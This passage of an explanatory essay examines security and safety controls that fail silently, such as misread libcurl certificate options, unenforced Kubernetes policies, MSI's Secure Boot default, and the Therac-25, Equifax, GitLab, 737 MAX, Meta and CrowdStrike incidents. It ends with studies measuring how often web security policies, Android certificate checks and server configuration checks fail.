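- a genuine one from a trusted authority, for a domain called AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us

A correct program refuses all three. If a program accepted one, they read its source code to find out why, or reverse-engineered the program if the source was not public. PayPal's new toolkit would have refused the first two and accepted the third.

Payment toolkits from Amazon and PayPal failed, as did Amazon's Java library for managing its cloud servers, the shopping carts osCommerce, ZenCart, Ubercart and PrestaShop, Chase bank's Android app, and the instant messengers Trillian and AIM. The paper describes these failures individually and gives no failure rate, so it is better evidence of how such faults arise than of how common they are.

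Only some of the faults came from a misunderstood setting. The text browser Lynx looked for certificate errors only when a GnuTLS function returned a negative number, but the function returned 0 for an untrusted authority and reported the problem elsewhere. The Chase app replaced Android's standard check with a function that returned before doing the check, presumably because someone forgot to undo a temporary change. Amazon's Java library, whose developers had no misleading option in front of them, relied on a second library, which relied on a third that never compared names.

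Georgiev and colleagues blame most of the faults on badly designed interfaces, and they call libcurl's pair of options "almost perversely bad". Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, objected in daniel.haxx.se's *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012) that nobody had complained about the options in over ten years, that the researchers had not contacted him before publishing, and that PHP could have refused a yes-or-no value for that option. He changed it within a month all the same. The manual on curl's website gives the history:

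| Value of `VERIFYHOST` | Up to 7.28.0 | 7.28.1 to 7.65.3 | From 7.66.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No check of the name | No check of the name | No check of the name |
| 1 | A debugging mode, wrong names get through | An error, and the old value stays | Full check |
| 2 (the default) | Full check | Full check | Full check |

The new libcurl keeps the old value, which is 2 unless the program has changed it. A shop that installed the new libcurl was therefore protected even if it never updated PayPal's toolkit. The error message in the middle column would not have been enough, because PayPal's code ignores it.

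Stenberg still disputes the diagnosis. In *disabling cert checks*, on daniel.haxx.se, he reports that a February 2025 search of the code-sharing site GitHub found about 140,000 repositories containing the text `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, FALSE` and 153,000 more matches with 0 in place of `FALSE`. He notes that some of these have good reasons, and he concludes that a bad interface isn't why certificate checks are off. But he searched for `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER`, which has always taken yes or no, and not for the option that controls the name check. The results show that many programmers switch a check off deliberately, but not how many once switched off the name check while trying to switch it on. The researchers' explanation seems right for the PayPal code, since those two lines look correct to someone without the manual. A similar misreading has occurred in an AI agent's sandbox, where an empty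 list of permitted sites let the agent reach every site.

### A rule with nothing to enforce it

Kubernetes is a system that runs programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. By default, any program in the cluster can connect to any other. Suppose the company with the file store moves its accounts database to Kubernetes and wants to block all incoming connections until it has decided whom to let in. The administrator writes a NetworkPolicy:

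```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all
  namespace: accounts
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes:
  - Ingress
```

The empty braces select every program in the section of the cluster called "accounts". "Ingress" means incoming connections, and because the policy lists no exceptions, it blocks them all. When the administrator submits the file, Kubernetes answers:

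```
networkpolicy.networking.k8s.io/deny-all created
```

Kubernetes reports the "deny-all" policy as "created" because it has stored the policy. But it leaves enforcement to a network plugin, a separate component chosen by whoever sets up the cluster. Some plugins only carry traffic between machines. Flannel, a popular one, doesn't enforce policies on its own. On a cluster with no enforcement, the policy has no effect, and every program can still connect to the accounts database. The Kubernetes documentation warns about this, but the administrator sees the same "created" message whether or not the policy is enforced, and "deny-all" appears in the list of active policies either way.

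The administrator can test the policy by starting a temporary program elsewhere in the cluster and trying to connect to the database. If the connection opens, nothing is enforcing the policy. The fix is to install a network plugin that supports policies, such as Calico or Cilium. The policy file needs no change, but other forgotten policies will take effect at the same time, along with any mistakes in them.

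Two settings within one program can depend on each other in the same way. Georgiev and colleagues found that ZenCart's code for PayPal notifications set `VERIFYHOST`, which checks the name on a certificate, to the correct value of 2, but set `VERIFYPEER`, which checks that a trusted authority signed the certificate, to `FALSE`. The name check is useless without the signature check, because anybody can make a certificate with PayPal's name in it.

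### A status that repeats the setting

Secure Boot is a feature of a computer's firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. It should refuse to start an operating system unless the system is signed with a key the firmware trusts, which keeps out malicious software that would load before any antivirus program. In December 2022, Dawid Potocki set up Secure Boot on a new desktop computer with an MSI motherboard. He reported that the firmware started every operating system image he gave it, trusted or not (Potocki, 2023, *MSI's (in)Secure Boot*).

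Five days later he found the cause in a submenu called "Image Execution Policy". It determines what the firmware does when an image fails the signature check, and MSI had set it to "Always Execute". According to HotHardware's *Researcher Claims Windows 11 Secure Boot Is Broken*, both the firmware's menu and Windows showed Secure Boot as enabled. Windows could not detect that the firmware would run images that failed the check.

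Potocki then checked which other boards had the same default. He extracted the list of settings from MSI's firmware files and searched it with a short script, which he says he ran 1,989 times. He found the default on a wide range of MSI's desktop boards, but not on its laptops or in firmware from six other manufacturers. On one board it had arrived with a January 2022 update whose list of changes didn't mention it. MSI did not answer his messages. After the press reported the story, it said the setting was deliberate. PC Gamer's *Most MSI motherboards will allow any code to run* quotes MSI's explanation that "Always Execute" made the boards compatible with more components and systems, and that users worried about security could change it. MSI also promised new firmware with "Deny Execute" as the default.

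I'd count this as a silent failure for the people who relied on Secure Boot, even though MSI's engineers knew. MSI had told those people nothing, and a user who reads "enabled" has no reason to look for another setting that cancels it. One could still call it an openly weak control, since anyone who opened the submenu could see the setting.

The second case concerns protection against plug-in hardware. Some devices, such as graphics cards, can read and write a computer's memory directly. A component called the IOMMU restricts which parts of memory they can reach, and the firmware has to set it up before the operating system loads. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) describes firmware that reported this protection as active even though it had not set up the IOMMU correctly. Someone with physical access could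 plug in a malicious device and read or change the memory while the computer was starting.

Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the game company Riot Games found the fault. CERT/CC, which coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, published its note in December 2025, four months after notifying the first manufacturers. Of the 24 companies in the note, four had affected products (ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI), six did not, and the status of the other 14 was unknown. The fix is new firmware, but ASUS also tells customers to set the protection to "Enable with Full Protection" after updating. In its statement, Gigabyte classifies the fault as CWE-693, the broad entry for failed protection mechanisms.

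On the MSI boards, a user could look up the true state in a menu. With the IOMMU fault, the firmware's report was false, so checking more settings would not have helped.

### What a review, a type system or a test would have caught

A type system is the set of rules a programming language uses to keep different kinds of values apart, so that a program can't, for instance, use a name where it needs a number. A behavioural test attempts something the control should block.

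| Mechanism | Code review | Type system | Behavioural test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error code read as success | Yes, if the reviewer knows every possible result | Yes | Only with an input that causes an error |
| Skipped check | Probably | Only if the design ties the result to the check | Yes, with a wrong signature |
| Misleading setting | Only with the manual at hand | Yes | Yes, with a valid certificate for another name |
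| Rule without enforcement | Not from the rule alone | No | Yes, with one forbidden connection |
| Status taken from the setting | Only with access to the firmware | No | Yes, sometimes with special hardware |

An audit found the GnuTLS fault, but by then it had been in every version of the library. For Apple's extra line, ImperialViolet gives only Langley's opinion that two of his colleagues would have caught it if he had made the same mistake. A reviewer would probably have approved PayPal's two lines, and the NetworkPolicy is correct as written.

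C's type checking didn't catch the OpenSSL and GnuTLS faults because "wrong signature" and "error during the check" were both plain numbers. In a language such as Rust, a function can return either an answer or an error, and the compiler won't accept the result as a yes or no until the code handles both. An option that accepted only named values, such as "full check", would likewise have rejected PayPal's `TRUE`. Type checking doesn't normally catch a skipped check, but a programmer could write Apple's function to return a "verified key", a value that only the signature check can create. A jump past the check would then leave the function with nothing to return, and the compiler would reject the program. An ordinary compiler warning might also have been enough to reveal the fault, but Langley found that two widely used compilers gave none for a small program with the same fault, even with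 the option named "all warnings". One of them had a suitable warning that programmers could switch on separately.

A behavioural test could in principle have exposed all five without access to the source code, but the choice of input matters. OpenSSL refused a well-formed forgery, so a tester who tried only that would have concluded that the check worked. One way around this is to generate strange inputs in bulk. *TrustBase* (2016) recounts that Brubaker and colleagues assembled millions of random certificates from parts of real ones and found hundreds of flaws in popular TLS libraries and browsers. To find Apple's fault, a tester needs a server that deliberately signs with the wrong key, and Langley pointed out that this means writing a separate version of TLS that can misbehave on request. He couldn't recall whether the Chrome team had a test for this exact case.

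Certificate tests are much easier to run now. The tool in *Browser Security Posture Analysis* (2025) has the browser load pages from badssl.com, a public site with expired, self-signed and otherwise faulty certificates, and reports a pass if the browser refuses them. The result can still mislead on a company network where a security proxy decrypts and re-encrypts traffic. The proxy may replace the faulty certificate with one the browser correctly trusts, so the browser fails the test even though it never received the faulty certificate.

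## What happened when such failures caused accidents, breaches and outages?

Auditors and researchers found most of the faults in TLS libraries and motherboard firmware by looking for them. In six other cases, the control was needed before anyone had repaired it, and in most of them people died or lost data or service as a result. Congress's auditors and a House committee both reported on the Equifax breach. For GitLab, Meta and CrowdStrike, the fullest account of the control comes from the company that built or ran it. Such a company knows the details but also has to consider lawsuits and its reputation.

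### Therac-25: a counter that rolled over to zero

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by the Canadian company AECL, gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so information about how AECL developed the software is incomplete. The standard account, Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), is based on public documents.

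A turntable inside the machine moved one set of equipment into the beam's path for electron treatment and another for X-ray treatment. *Turntable Positioning*, a sidebar to the same study, describes a third position, used for lining up the patient. The beam should never come on in this position, because no treatment equipment is in its path.

The software had a check for this. While the operator prepared a treatment, a setup routine ran several hundred times as it waited for the rest of the machine. On each pass, it added 1 to a variable called Class3 so that the value would not be zero. A nonzero value made another routine check the turntable. But Class3 was a single byte, which can only hold numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0. The program therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass.

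An overdose occurred only if the operator pressed the "set" button during one of those passes while the turntable was in the wrong position. This happened at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, on 17 January 1987. The University of Washington's *Software Can Kill* quotes Leveson's description. The patient was due to receive a total of 86 rads. The screen showed "beam ready", the operator turned the beam on, and the patient reported a burning feeling in the chest. The patient died of complications in April. Wilfrid Laurier University's *How to Kill People with Bad Software* gives an estimated dose of 8,000 to 10,000 rads, roughly a hundred times the prescription.

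Investigators could not reproduce the fault at Yakima, according to Leveson and Turner. This is unsurprising, because the check worked 255 times out of 256. If a tester had moved the turntable to the wrong position and tried to start a treatment, the check would almost certainly have blocked it.

It isn't clear how long the counter had been skipping checks. The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, had used its Therac-25 since about early 1984, so the fault may have been there for three years. A patient at Yakima also developed striped burns on her hip after treatment in December 1985. AECL told the hospital that no malfunction of the machine could have caused them. The hospital's physicist later explained that the staff believed this because AECL had installed new safety devices three months earlier and claimed that they made the machine safer by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of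 100,000. The staff changed their minds only after the second overdose. It is uncertain whether the counter caused the first one.

*Therac++*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes the repair to the code, which now sets Class3 to a fixed nonzero value. In February 1987, AECL also announced new hardware, including a circuit that stops the beam after a single pulse of too much radiation, whatever the software does. Leveson and Turner consider this kind of independent protection more important than repairing individual bugs, and the machine's history supports them. Two patients in Tyler had died in 1986 because of a different software fault, in the code for correcting a prescription, and AECL's measures after those deaths left the counter in place.

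### Equifax: an inspection device with an expired certificate

Equifax is one of the three large US credit bureaus, which collect information about how people borrow and repay money. In March 2017 the US government warned of a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building websites. Equifax used Struts in a portal where people could dispute errors in their records. According to GAO's *Data Protection* (2018), a review by Congress's auditors, Equifax sent the warning to an out-of-date mailing list, so the people responsible for the portal never received it. A week later Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but this control failed silently and missed the portal. Attackers entered through the portal on 13 May.

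Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of such an attack. The device needed a valid digital certificate to inspect encrypted traffic, probably because it had to decrypt the traffic first, as a specialist told TechTarget. After the certificate expired, the device let encrypted traffic through uninspected. When an online shop's certificate expires, customers see a browser warning and complain, but no customer used this device.

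The Equifax attackers worked over encrypted connections for about 76 days. They found a file of unencrypted usernames and passwords that let them into 48 more databases, and they sent about 9,000 queries. The House Oversight Committee majority staff's *Equifax Report* (2018) counts 265 occasions on which the attackers found unencrypted personal data. GAO says the breach affected at least 145.5 million people in the US and nearly a million abroad, while the House report puts the total at about 148 million.

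On 29 July a network administrator found the failure during a routine configuration check of the company's equipment. He replaced the certificate, and the device began to inspect encrypted traffic again. He immediately saw signs of an intrusion, and Equifax took the portal offline the next day.

GAO and the House staff disagree about how long the device had been blind. GAO writes that the certificate had expired about 10 months before the breach occurred. IT World Canada's *Congress report* quotes the House staff's figure, which is 19 months before the discovery of the breach. The two periods end at different points, since the breach began in May and Equifax discovered it in July. But this accounts for only about two and a half months of the difference:

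| | Counted back from | Certificate expired in about | Total time until 29 July 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Start of the breach, 13 May 2017 | July 2016 | 12½ months |
| House staff | Discovery, 29 July 2017 | End of December 2015 | 19 months |

The other six and a half months come from a real disagreement about when the certificate expired. GAO took its date from Equifax officials and did not independently verify the company's controls. Equifax said it disagreed with many of the House staff's factual findings (SiliconANGLE, 2018). Both dates are long before the attackers arrived.

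Equifax told GAO that it had written new policies for protecting data and installed new tools to monitor network traffic continuously. GAO did not assess whether these worked.

### GitLab: backups a few bytes long

GitLab.com stores programmers' source code, comments and task lists. Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer deleted the data on its main database server, thinking he was working on another server. He stopped the command after a second or two, but only 4.5 GB of about 300 GB remained (GitLab, 2017, working notes published during the outage).

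A scheduled job was supposed to back up GitLab's database once a day, but when the team looked for the backups, they found files of only a few bytes. GitLab ran a PostgreSQL 9.6 database, and the job used the copying tool from version 9.2, which cannot copy a newer database. According to a stored copy of GitLab's notes, the company's software chose the newer tool only if a certain file gave the version as 9.6, and that file didn't exist on the machines that ran the job.

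The backup job was designed to send an email when a backup failed. The blogger Vivian Voss explains that GitLab's mail system rejected these emails under DMARC, a standard that lets mail servers refuse messages that don't prove who sent them. Without the emails, failed backups looked to staff like successful ones. Voss writes that this went on for months, until the deletion exposed it.

GitLab recovered most of the data through luck. About six hours before the deletion, the same engineer had copied the database by hand for unrelated work. GitLab restored that copy but lost all the changes users had made to the database between 17:20 and midnight. *Postmortem of GitLab Database Outage of January 31* estimates that the loss affected about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new accounts. The code survived because it was not in the database.

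GitLab's list of preventive measures includes automatic tests that restore the backups and a named person responsible for keeping data safe. In *GitLab PostgresMortem*, his slides about the outage, database consultant Lesovsky calls some of the measures unnecessary but writes "YES!" next to the restore tests.

### Boeing 737 MAX: an alert tied to an optional indicator

The 737 MAX has two vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If one vane gives a wrong reading, the two disagree, and a cockpit alert is supposed to tell the pilots. Boeing intended every MAX to have this alert. But according to Boeing's May 2019 statement, reproduced by ASDNews (2019), the display software it received linked the alert to an optional indicator that shows the angle itself. Aviation Today's *Boeing Knew the AOA Disagree Alert on the 737 MAX Didn’t Work* (2019) reports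 that about one fifth of buyers chose the indicator. On the other aircraft, the alert never appeared, whatever the vanes measured.

Boeing's engineers found the fault in 2017, before any accident and within several months of the first deliveries. The company concluded that the fault did not affect safety, and told neither the airlines nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft. Pilots of the affected jets had no way to tell that the fault was there.

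In October 2018 a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed. On 6 November Boeing sent operators a bulletin about wrong angle-of-attack readings, and a day later the FAA issued a directive. Both documents listed the alert among the signs of a wrong reading and said it worked only on aircraft with the indicator. AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019) reports that Boeing told the FAA only then what its engineers had found the year before. An FAA official said that Boeing had waited 13 months (Insurance Journal, 2019). Southwest Airlines also learned only after the crash that the alerts on its jets didn't work without the indicator, a spokesman said (Claims Journal, 2019).

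The public learned of the fault in April 2019, after a second jet, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, had crashed. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing says pilot alert on 737 Max was ‘not activated as intended’* (2019) reported Boeing's admission. Neither aircraft had a working alert. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators suspected that in both, a wrong angle-of-attack reading had triggered a flawed program that pushed the nose down.

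Boeing maintains that the alert gives supplementary information and that nobody has ever considered it a safety feature on commercial jets. A company review board reached the same conclusion in December 2018. This is open to doubt, since Boeing had just told pilots in a bulletin to treat the alert as a sign of the problem. But the alert would not have stopped the program from pushing the nose down. It could only have warned the crew that one of the vanes was probably wrong, and they would still have had to work out what to do.

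Boeing's remedy was a software update that makes the alert work on every MAX, with or without the indicator, according to the part of its statement reproduced in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*.

### Two checking tools: Meta in 2021 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Some controls protect a company from its own staff's mistakes by checking each command or update before it takes effect and rejecting any that would do damage. Meta and CrowdStrike both had such a control, but each one approved a damaging change that it should have rejected.

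On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) ran a command meant to check the capacity of the private cable network that connects the company's data centres. The command disconnected the whole network instead. Facebook (2021) said the next day that an audit tool checks such commands, but a bug had kept it from stopping this one.

The loss then spread because other safety mechanisms worked. The servers that translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses stop advertising themselves if they can't reach the data centres, since that usually means something is wrong with their own connection. This time none of them could reach the data centres, so they all stopped advertising themselves and the rest of the internet could no longer find Facebook. Engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. *The Router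 Change That Deleted Facebook* (2026) cites Reuters' figures that the outage lasted nearly six hours and affected 3.5 billion users.

It is unknown how long the audit tool had been broken. When Communications of the ACM asked about the tool, a spokesman replied that the company had nothing to add to its blog post. In that post, the company promises more testing and more drills, including some that simulate losing the whole network, but does not describe a repair to the tool.

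CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which runs deep inside Windows and looks for signs of an attack. The company sends Falcon new detection rules over the internet, and a program called the Content Validator checks each rule before release. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes how a faulty rule passed this check on 19 July 2024.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, each containing a pattern for Falcon to compare with one piece of information about what the computer was doing. But the code that collected this information supplied only 20 pieces, so Falcon had nothing to compare with the 21st field.

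At first this made no difference, because all the early rules had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st field. Falcon never had to read the missing piece of information. One of the two new rules on 19 July had a specific pattern there. Falcon tried to read a 21st piece of information from a list of 20, read memory outside the list, and crashed. Because Falcon runs so deep in the system, Windows crashed too.

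| | 21st field of the rule | Content Validator | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | Wildcard | Expects 21 pieces of information, approves | Doesn't look at the 21st, works |
| 19 July 2024 | A specific pattern | Expects 21 pieces of information, approves | Looks for the 21st of 20, crashes |

The Validator ran as usual. It checked the rule against a definition file that specified 21 pieces of information, and the rule matched. It did not check whether the definition matched the code inside Falcon.

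The mismatch had existed since 28 February, nearly five months earlier, and several tests had failed to reveal it. CrowdStrike's automated tests for the new type used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test on 5 March used a rule that matched every possible value. Four rules then went out to customers and worked, but they also had a wildcard in the 21st field, so they could not show what would happen without one. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists these successful releases, along with trust in the Validator, as reasons for releasing the July rules.

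CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million Windows computers (Infosecurity Magazine, *CrowdStrike Shares How a Rapid Response Content Update Caused Global Outage*). The crashes grounded flights, took television stations off air, and disrupted banks and hospitals (ABC News, *Crowdstrike blames update for letting bad data slip through*). Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows computers with Falcon were back online.

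CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs to 21, made Falcon check the length of a list before reading from it, and added a build-time check that the definition and the code agree. It now tests every field with a non-wildcard value. It also sends new rules to a small group of computers first, so a faulty rule that gets past the Validator should crash far fewer machines.

### The six cases side by side

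| Case | Control | Why it did not act | Unnoticed for | What exposed it | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Check of the turntable's position | A one-byte counter returned to zero | Perhaps three years | An overdose | One patient died | Fixed value, independent hardware |
| Equifax | Inspection of encrypted traffic | Expired certificate | 12½ or 19 months | A routine check | Theft of data on about 148 million people | New policies and monitoring tools |
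| GitLab | Daily backup, with emails about failures | Wrong version of a tool, rejected emails | Months | An accidental deletion | Loss of over six hours of changes | Restore tests, a responsible person |
| 737 MAX | Alert when two vanes disagree | Link to an optional indicator | Several months at Boeing, over a year at airlines | Boeing's engineers, then a crash | Disputed | Software update |
| Meta | Audit of commands | Unspecified bug | Unknown | A maintenance command | Outage of nearly six hours | More tests and drills |
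| CrowdStrike | Validation of new rules | Expected 21 inputs where the code supplied 20 | Nearly five months | The first rule that needed the 21st input | 8.5 million crashed computers | Correct count, more checks, gradual release |

Apart from Boeing, none of these organisations seems to have known that its control had failed until an incident or a routine check revealed it. Equifax found its failure through a check, but by then the attack had gone unnoticed for 76 days.

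### Did the dead control cause the harm or let it continue?

In every case in the table, the control's failure led to damage only because something else also went wrong, such as a bad command or an engineer working on the wrong server. Nowlan and Heap would call each case a multiple failure. One can still ask whether a working control would have prevented the harm.

A working check would probably have prevented the Yakima accident, because it would have found the turntable in the wrong position and the machine would not have turned on the beam. Meta's audit tool would have stopped the command, and CrowdStrike's Validator would have rejected the rule. In all three cases, the control was meant to act before the harm began, and its failure was one of the causes. CrowdStrike also blames the missing length check inside Falcon, which would have prevented the crash even if the Validator had approved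 the rule.

At Equifax and GitLab, something other than the failed control started the harm. The Equifax attackers got in through the flaw in Apache Struts, and a working inspection device might not have kept them out, but it could have shortened the intrusion. The administrator saw signs of the intrusion as soon as the device worked again, which suggests that someone could have seen them in May. But he was looking at the device because he had just repaired it, and it's hard to know how quickly anyone would have reacted to an alert on an ordinary day.

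GitLab's backup could not have prevented the deletion either, only limited the loss. Its failure may have made very little difference, because GitLab restored a copy that someone happened to have made about six hours before the deletion. A daily backup is on average 12 hours old when someone needs it. A working backup would have been newer than the copy only if it had run in those six hours, a chance of about one in four. Without that copy, the backup's failure would have mattered much more.

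The 737 MAX doesn't fit either group well. The alert reports a fault and leaves the response to the crew, so its absence did not cause the nose to drop. Boeing and its critics disagree about whether the alert would have helped the pilots in time.

Repairing the failed control is not always enough to prevent another incident. If Equifax had only renewed its certificate, the next attackers could still have entered through another unpatched flaw, though Equifax would probably have noticed them sooner. But a correct Validator alone would have prevented the crashes of 19 July.

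### What case reports cannot show

All six cases are known because something bad happened. When a control fails and no demand comes, usually nobody writes a report about it.

The Therac-20, an older machine related to the Therac-25, shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. It had the same fault that killed the two patients in Tyler, but separate hardware kept the beam off, so the fault only blew fuses. At the University of Chicago this happened up to three times a week when new students practised on the machine, then stopped for months. Leveson and Turner recount that a physicist there found the cause only because he had heard about the Therac-25 and looked for the same fault.

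A similar comparison is possible within one company, Equifax. House staff found that it had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring important parts of its business. The expired certificate for the dispute portal's traffic became famous because thieves used that portal. The committee's published findings, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, do not cover whether anything went undetected because of the others.

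Case reports also give a distorted picture of how long silent failures last. Suppose a company needs its backup once a year on average, at random times. If the backup is broken for a week, the chance that someone needs it in that time is about 2%. If it is broken for a year, the chance is about 63%. Long failures are therefore much more likely to cause an incident and be reported. The months and years in the table may be typical of failures that cause accidents, but most silent failures are probably shorter and are repaired before they do harm.

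Six accidents also cannot show how common such failures are. To estimate that, we would need to know how many audit tools, backups and alarms were working at the same time, and Meta has not even said how often its audit tool had stopped a bad command before October 2021.

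## How common are controls that do not work?

The six accidents don't show how many audit tools, backups and alarms are not working at any given moment, and nobody seems to have measured that. Researchers have measured narrower things, such as how many websites publish a security policy that stops nothing and how many phone apps accept a false certificate. Some of their results are below 10% and others above 90%, mainly because the studies count different things.

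### Website policies that let any script run

Suppose an online shop lets customers write reviews and forgets to filter them. An attacker posts a review that contains a script, a small program, and the browser of everyone who opens the page runs it as if it came from the shop. The script can then read what customers type. This attack is called cross-site scripting, and the main defence is to filter the reviews. A Content Security Policy (CSP) is a second defence in case the filter has a hole. It is a line that the site sends with each page to tell the browser which scripts it may run:

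```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' cdn.example.com
```

With this policy, the browser runs script files from the shop's own address and from cdn.example.com. It refuses scripts written directly into the page, such as the one in the review. But many shops write scripts of their own directly into their pages, and the policy blocks those too. An extra keyword gets them working again:

```
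Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' 'unsafe-inline' cdn.example.com
```

Now the attacker's script runs as well. The site still has a policy, and the browser shows no warning.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, searched a Google index of about 106 billion web pages for such policies. They found them on about 1.7 million hosts (a host is a name such as shop.example.com). Many were copies, and more than 600,000 small shops on Alibaba shared a single policy. Without the copies, 26,011 different policies remained. A program then looked for four weaknesses in each:

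- The policy contains `unsafe-inline` but no nonce. (A nonce is a random one-time code that a site puts on its own scripts so that the browser can recognise them.)
- It doesn't restrict plug-ins such as Flash, which can run scripts too.
- It allows scripts from any address.
- It trusts a host that an attacker can use to run a script.

The last weakness, and the hardest to see, is that some hosts return data wrapped in a function call and let whoever sends the request choose the function, so an attacker can supply a command instead. Of the 15 hosts that policies allowed most often, 14 had a weakness of this general kind.

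| | Number | No protection against injected scripts |
|---|---|---|
| All different policies | 26,011 | 94.72% |
| Policies in force that restrict scripts | 22,425 | 94.68% |
| The strictest of these, without `unsafe-inline` or "any address" | 2,437 | 51.05% |
| Hosts with a policy | About 1.7 million | 99.34% |

The figure for hosts is the highest because a bad policy shared by many shops counts once among the policies but once per shop among the hosts. The third row probably comes closest to silent failure. These operators had done the tedious work of making their pages run without `unsafe-inline`, yet about half of them still got no protection, mostly because of a host they trusted. Weichselbaum and colleagues think the true figures are higher, since their program checked for only some of the ways around a policy. One of the four weaknesses matters less today because browsers no longer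 run Flash.

The study doesn't show what the operators believed. The keyword begins with "unsafe", so they may have known it was risky, and Weichselbaum and colleagues suspect that some sites needed it while they were still rewriting their pages. Other sites may be unable to remove it. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) describes an experiment by Steffens and colleagues in which 86% of sites would have needed the keyword, because scripts on their pages add inline code while they run.

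Operators can also put a policy in report-only mode, in which the browser reports a forbidden script but runs it anyway. Roth, Barron and colleagues, in *Complex Security Policy*, used archived web pages to track the policies of 10,000 highly ranked sites. *Fetch Me If You Can* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same study, covering 2012 to 2018, and reports that 56% of sites never left report-only mode. An operator who chooses this mode presumably knows, at least at first, that it blocks nothing. Roth and colleagues also found a problem that an operator could easily miss, which is that some policies trusted hosts whose domain names had expired or contained a typo. Anyone can register such a name and serve scripts from it, and the policy looks as strict as before.

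The newest figures come from Report URI, a company that collects reports of CSP violations for websites. Its *Client-Side Security Reporting* describes a daily crawl of the top million sites, with results as of 13 June 2026. *Ten Years of Web Security* (2026), also by Report URI, found that 46.8% of the 170,057 policies in the crawl contained `unsafe-inline` and 24.7% used nonces. In 2016, 84.38% of distinct policies had `unsafe-inline` without a nonce.

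The 2016 study removed duplicates and covered a much larger part of the web, so the difference between the two sets of figures doesn't show that the problem has halved. The choice of sites can affect the results, which is why *You Get What You Sample* (2026) runs the same checks on two samples. Report URI's figures are also simple keyword counts. Some of the 79,464 policies with `unsafe-inline` may be safe, because modern browsers ignore the keyword when the policy also has a nonce. Some policies without the keyword may not stop injected scripts, because they trust an unsafe host or only control which sites may embed the page. The growth in nonces does look real, since less than 1% of the script rules in the 2016 study used one.

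### Certificate checks in Android apps

Georgiev and colleagues described individual programs that accepted false certificates. In the same year, Fahl, Harbach and colleagues (2012), in *Why Eve and Mallory Love Android*, studied how common this was among phone apps. They downloaded 13,500 popular free apps, searched the code automatically for certificate checks that accept too much, and found them in 1,074 apps, or 8%. In 790 of these, the code accepted every certificate, and in the other 284 it accepted a certificate regardless of the name on it.

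An app can contain such code without using it for anything important, so the researchers also chose 100 apps and attacked them by hand. They broke into the connections of 41 and captured passwords for banks, email and social networks. One was an antivirus app that downloaded its list of known viruses without a proper certificate check. The researchers could turn off its virus detection completely by sending it a false list. The failed certificate check let an attacker disable a second control, and the phone's owner would still have seen the app running.

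The 41% does not apply to apps in general, because the 100 apps were not a random sample. The 8% may be too high because of unused code, or too low because the search missed unusual mistakes.

Fahl returned to the question nine years later with a different group of researchers. By then Google had introduced a settings file for certificate checks, so that developers no longer had to write their own code, and had announced that its app store would block apps with unsafe checks. Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021), in *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, tested both measures:

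- Of the apps that used the new file to change the standard settings, 88.87% made them less secure.
- In a separate search of 15,000 apps, 5,511 still contained unsafe code for checking certificates, or about 37%.
- The researchers submitted deliberately vulnerable apps to the store, and it did not effectively block them.

The rise from 8% to 37% may not mean that apps got worse, because the two studies chose their apps differently and searched them with different tools. The first result includes many developers who weakened a setting on purpose, such as to allow unencrypted connections. The third comes from a test of only one control, but it is much closer to silent failure. Google had said publicly that the store blocked such apps, and developers and users had no reason to doubt this until someone tested it.

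### Settings that a program first reads in an emergency

Suppose the company with the file store adds a standby database, which should take over if the main one fails. An administrator enters both addresses:

```
main_database    = db1.example.com
standby_database = db2.exmaple.com
```

The second line has a typo. The file store needs the first address as soon as it starts, so a mistake there would show up immediately. It needs the second address only when the main database fails, and then it looks for a machine that doesn't exist. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, call this a latent configuration error, a wrong setting that has no visible effect until the program needs it.

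One study examined whether six widely used server programs, including the MySQL database and the Apache web server, check their settings when they start. It covered the settings that matter for keeping the service running and recovering from faults. Depending on the program, between 14.0% and 93.2% of these settings had no such check.

These percentages count missing checks, not how many administrators had entered a wrong value, and a missing check does no harm if the setting's value is right. The percentages varied widely even though all six programs were mature and popular, so a buyer can't infer from a program's reputation that it will detect a misspelt standby address.

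Xu and colleagues also built a tool, PCheck, that generates the missing checks from the program's own code. At start-up, it runs the instructions that would later use a setting, without lasting effects, and checks whether they fail. It detected more than 75% of the real errors they tried it on, including 37 that nobody had reported before.

### Error handlers and broken promises

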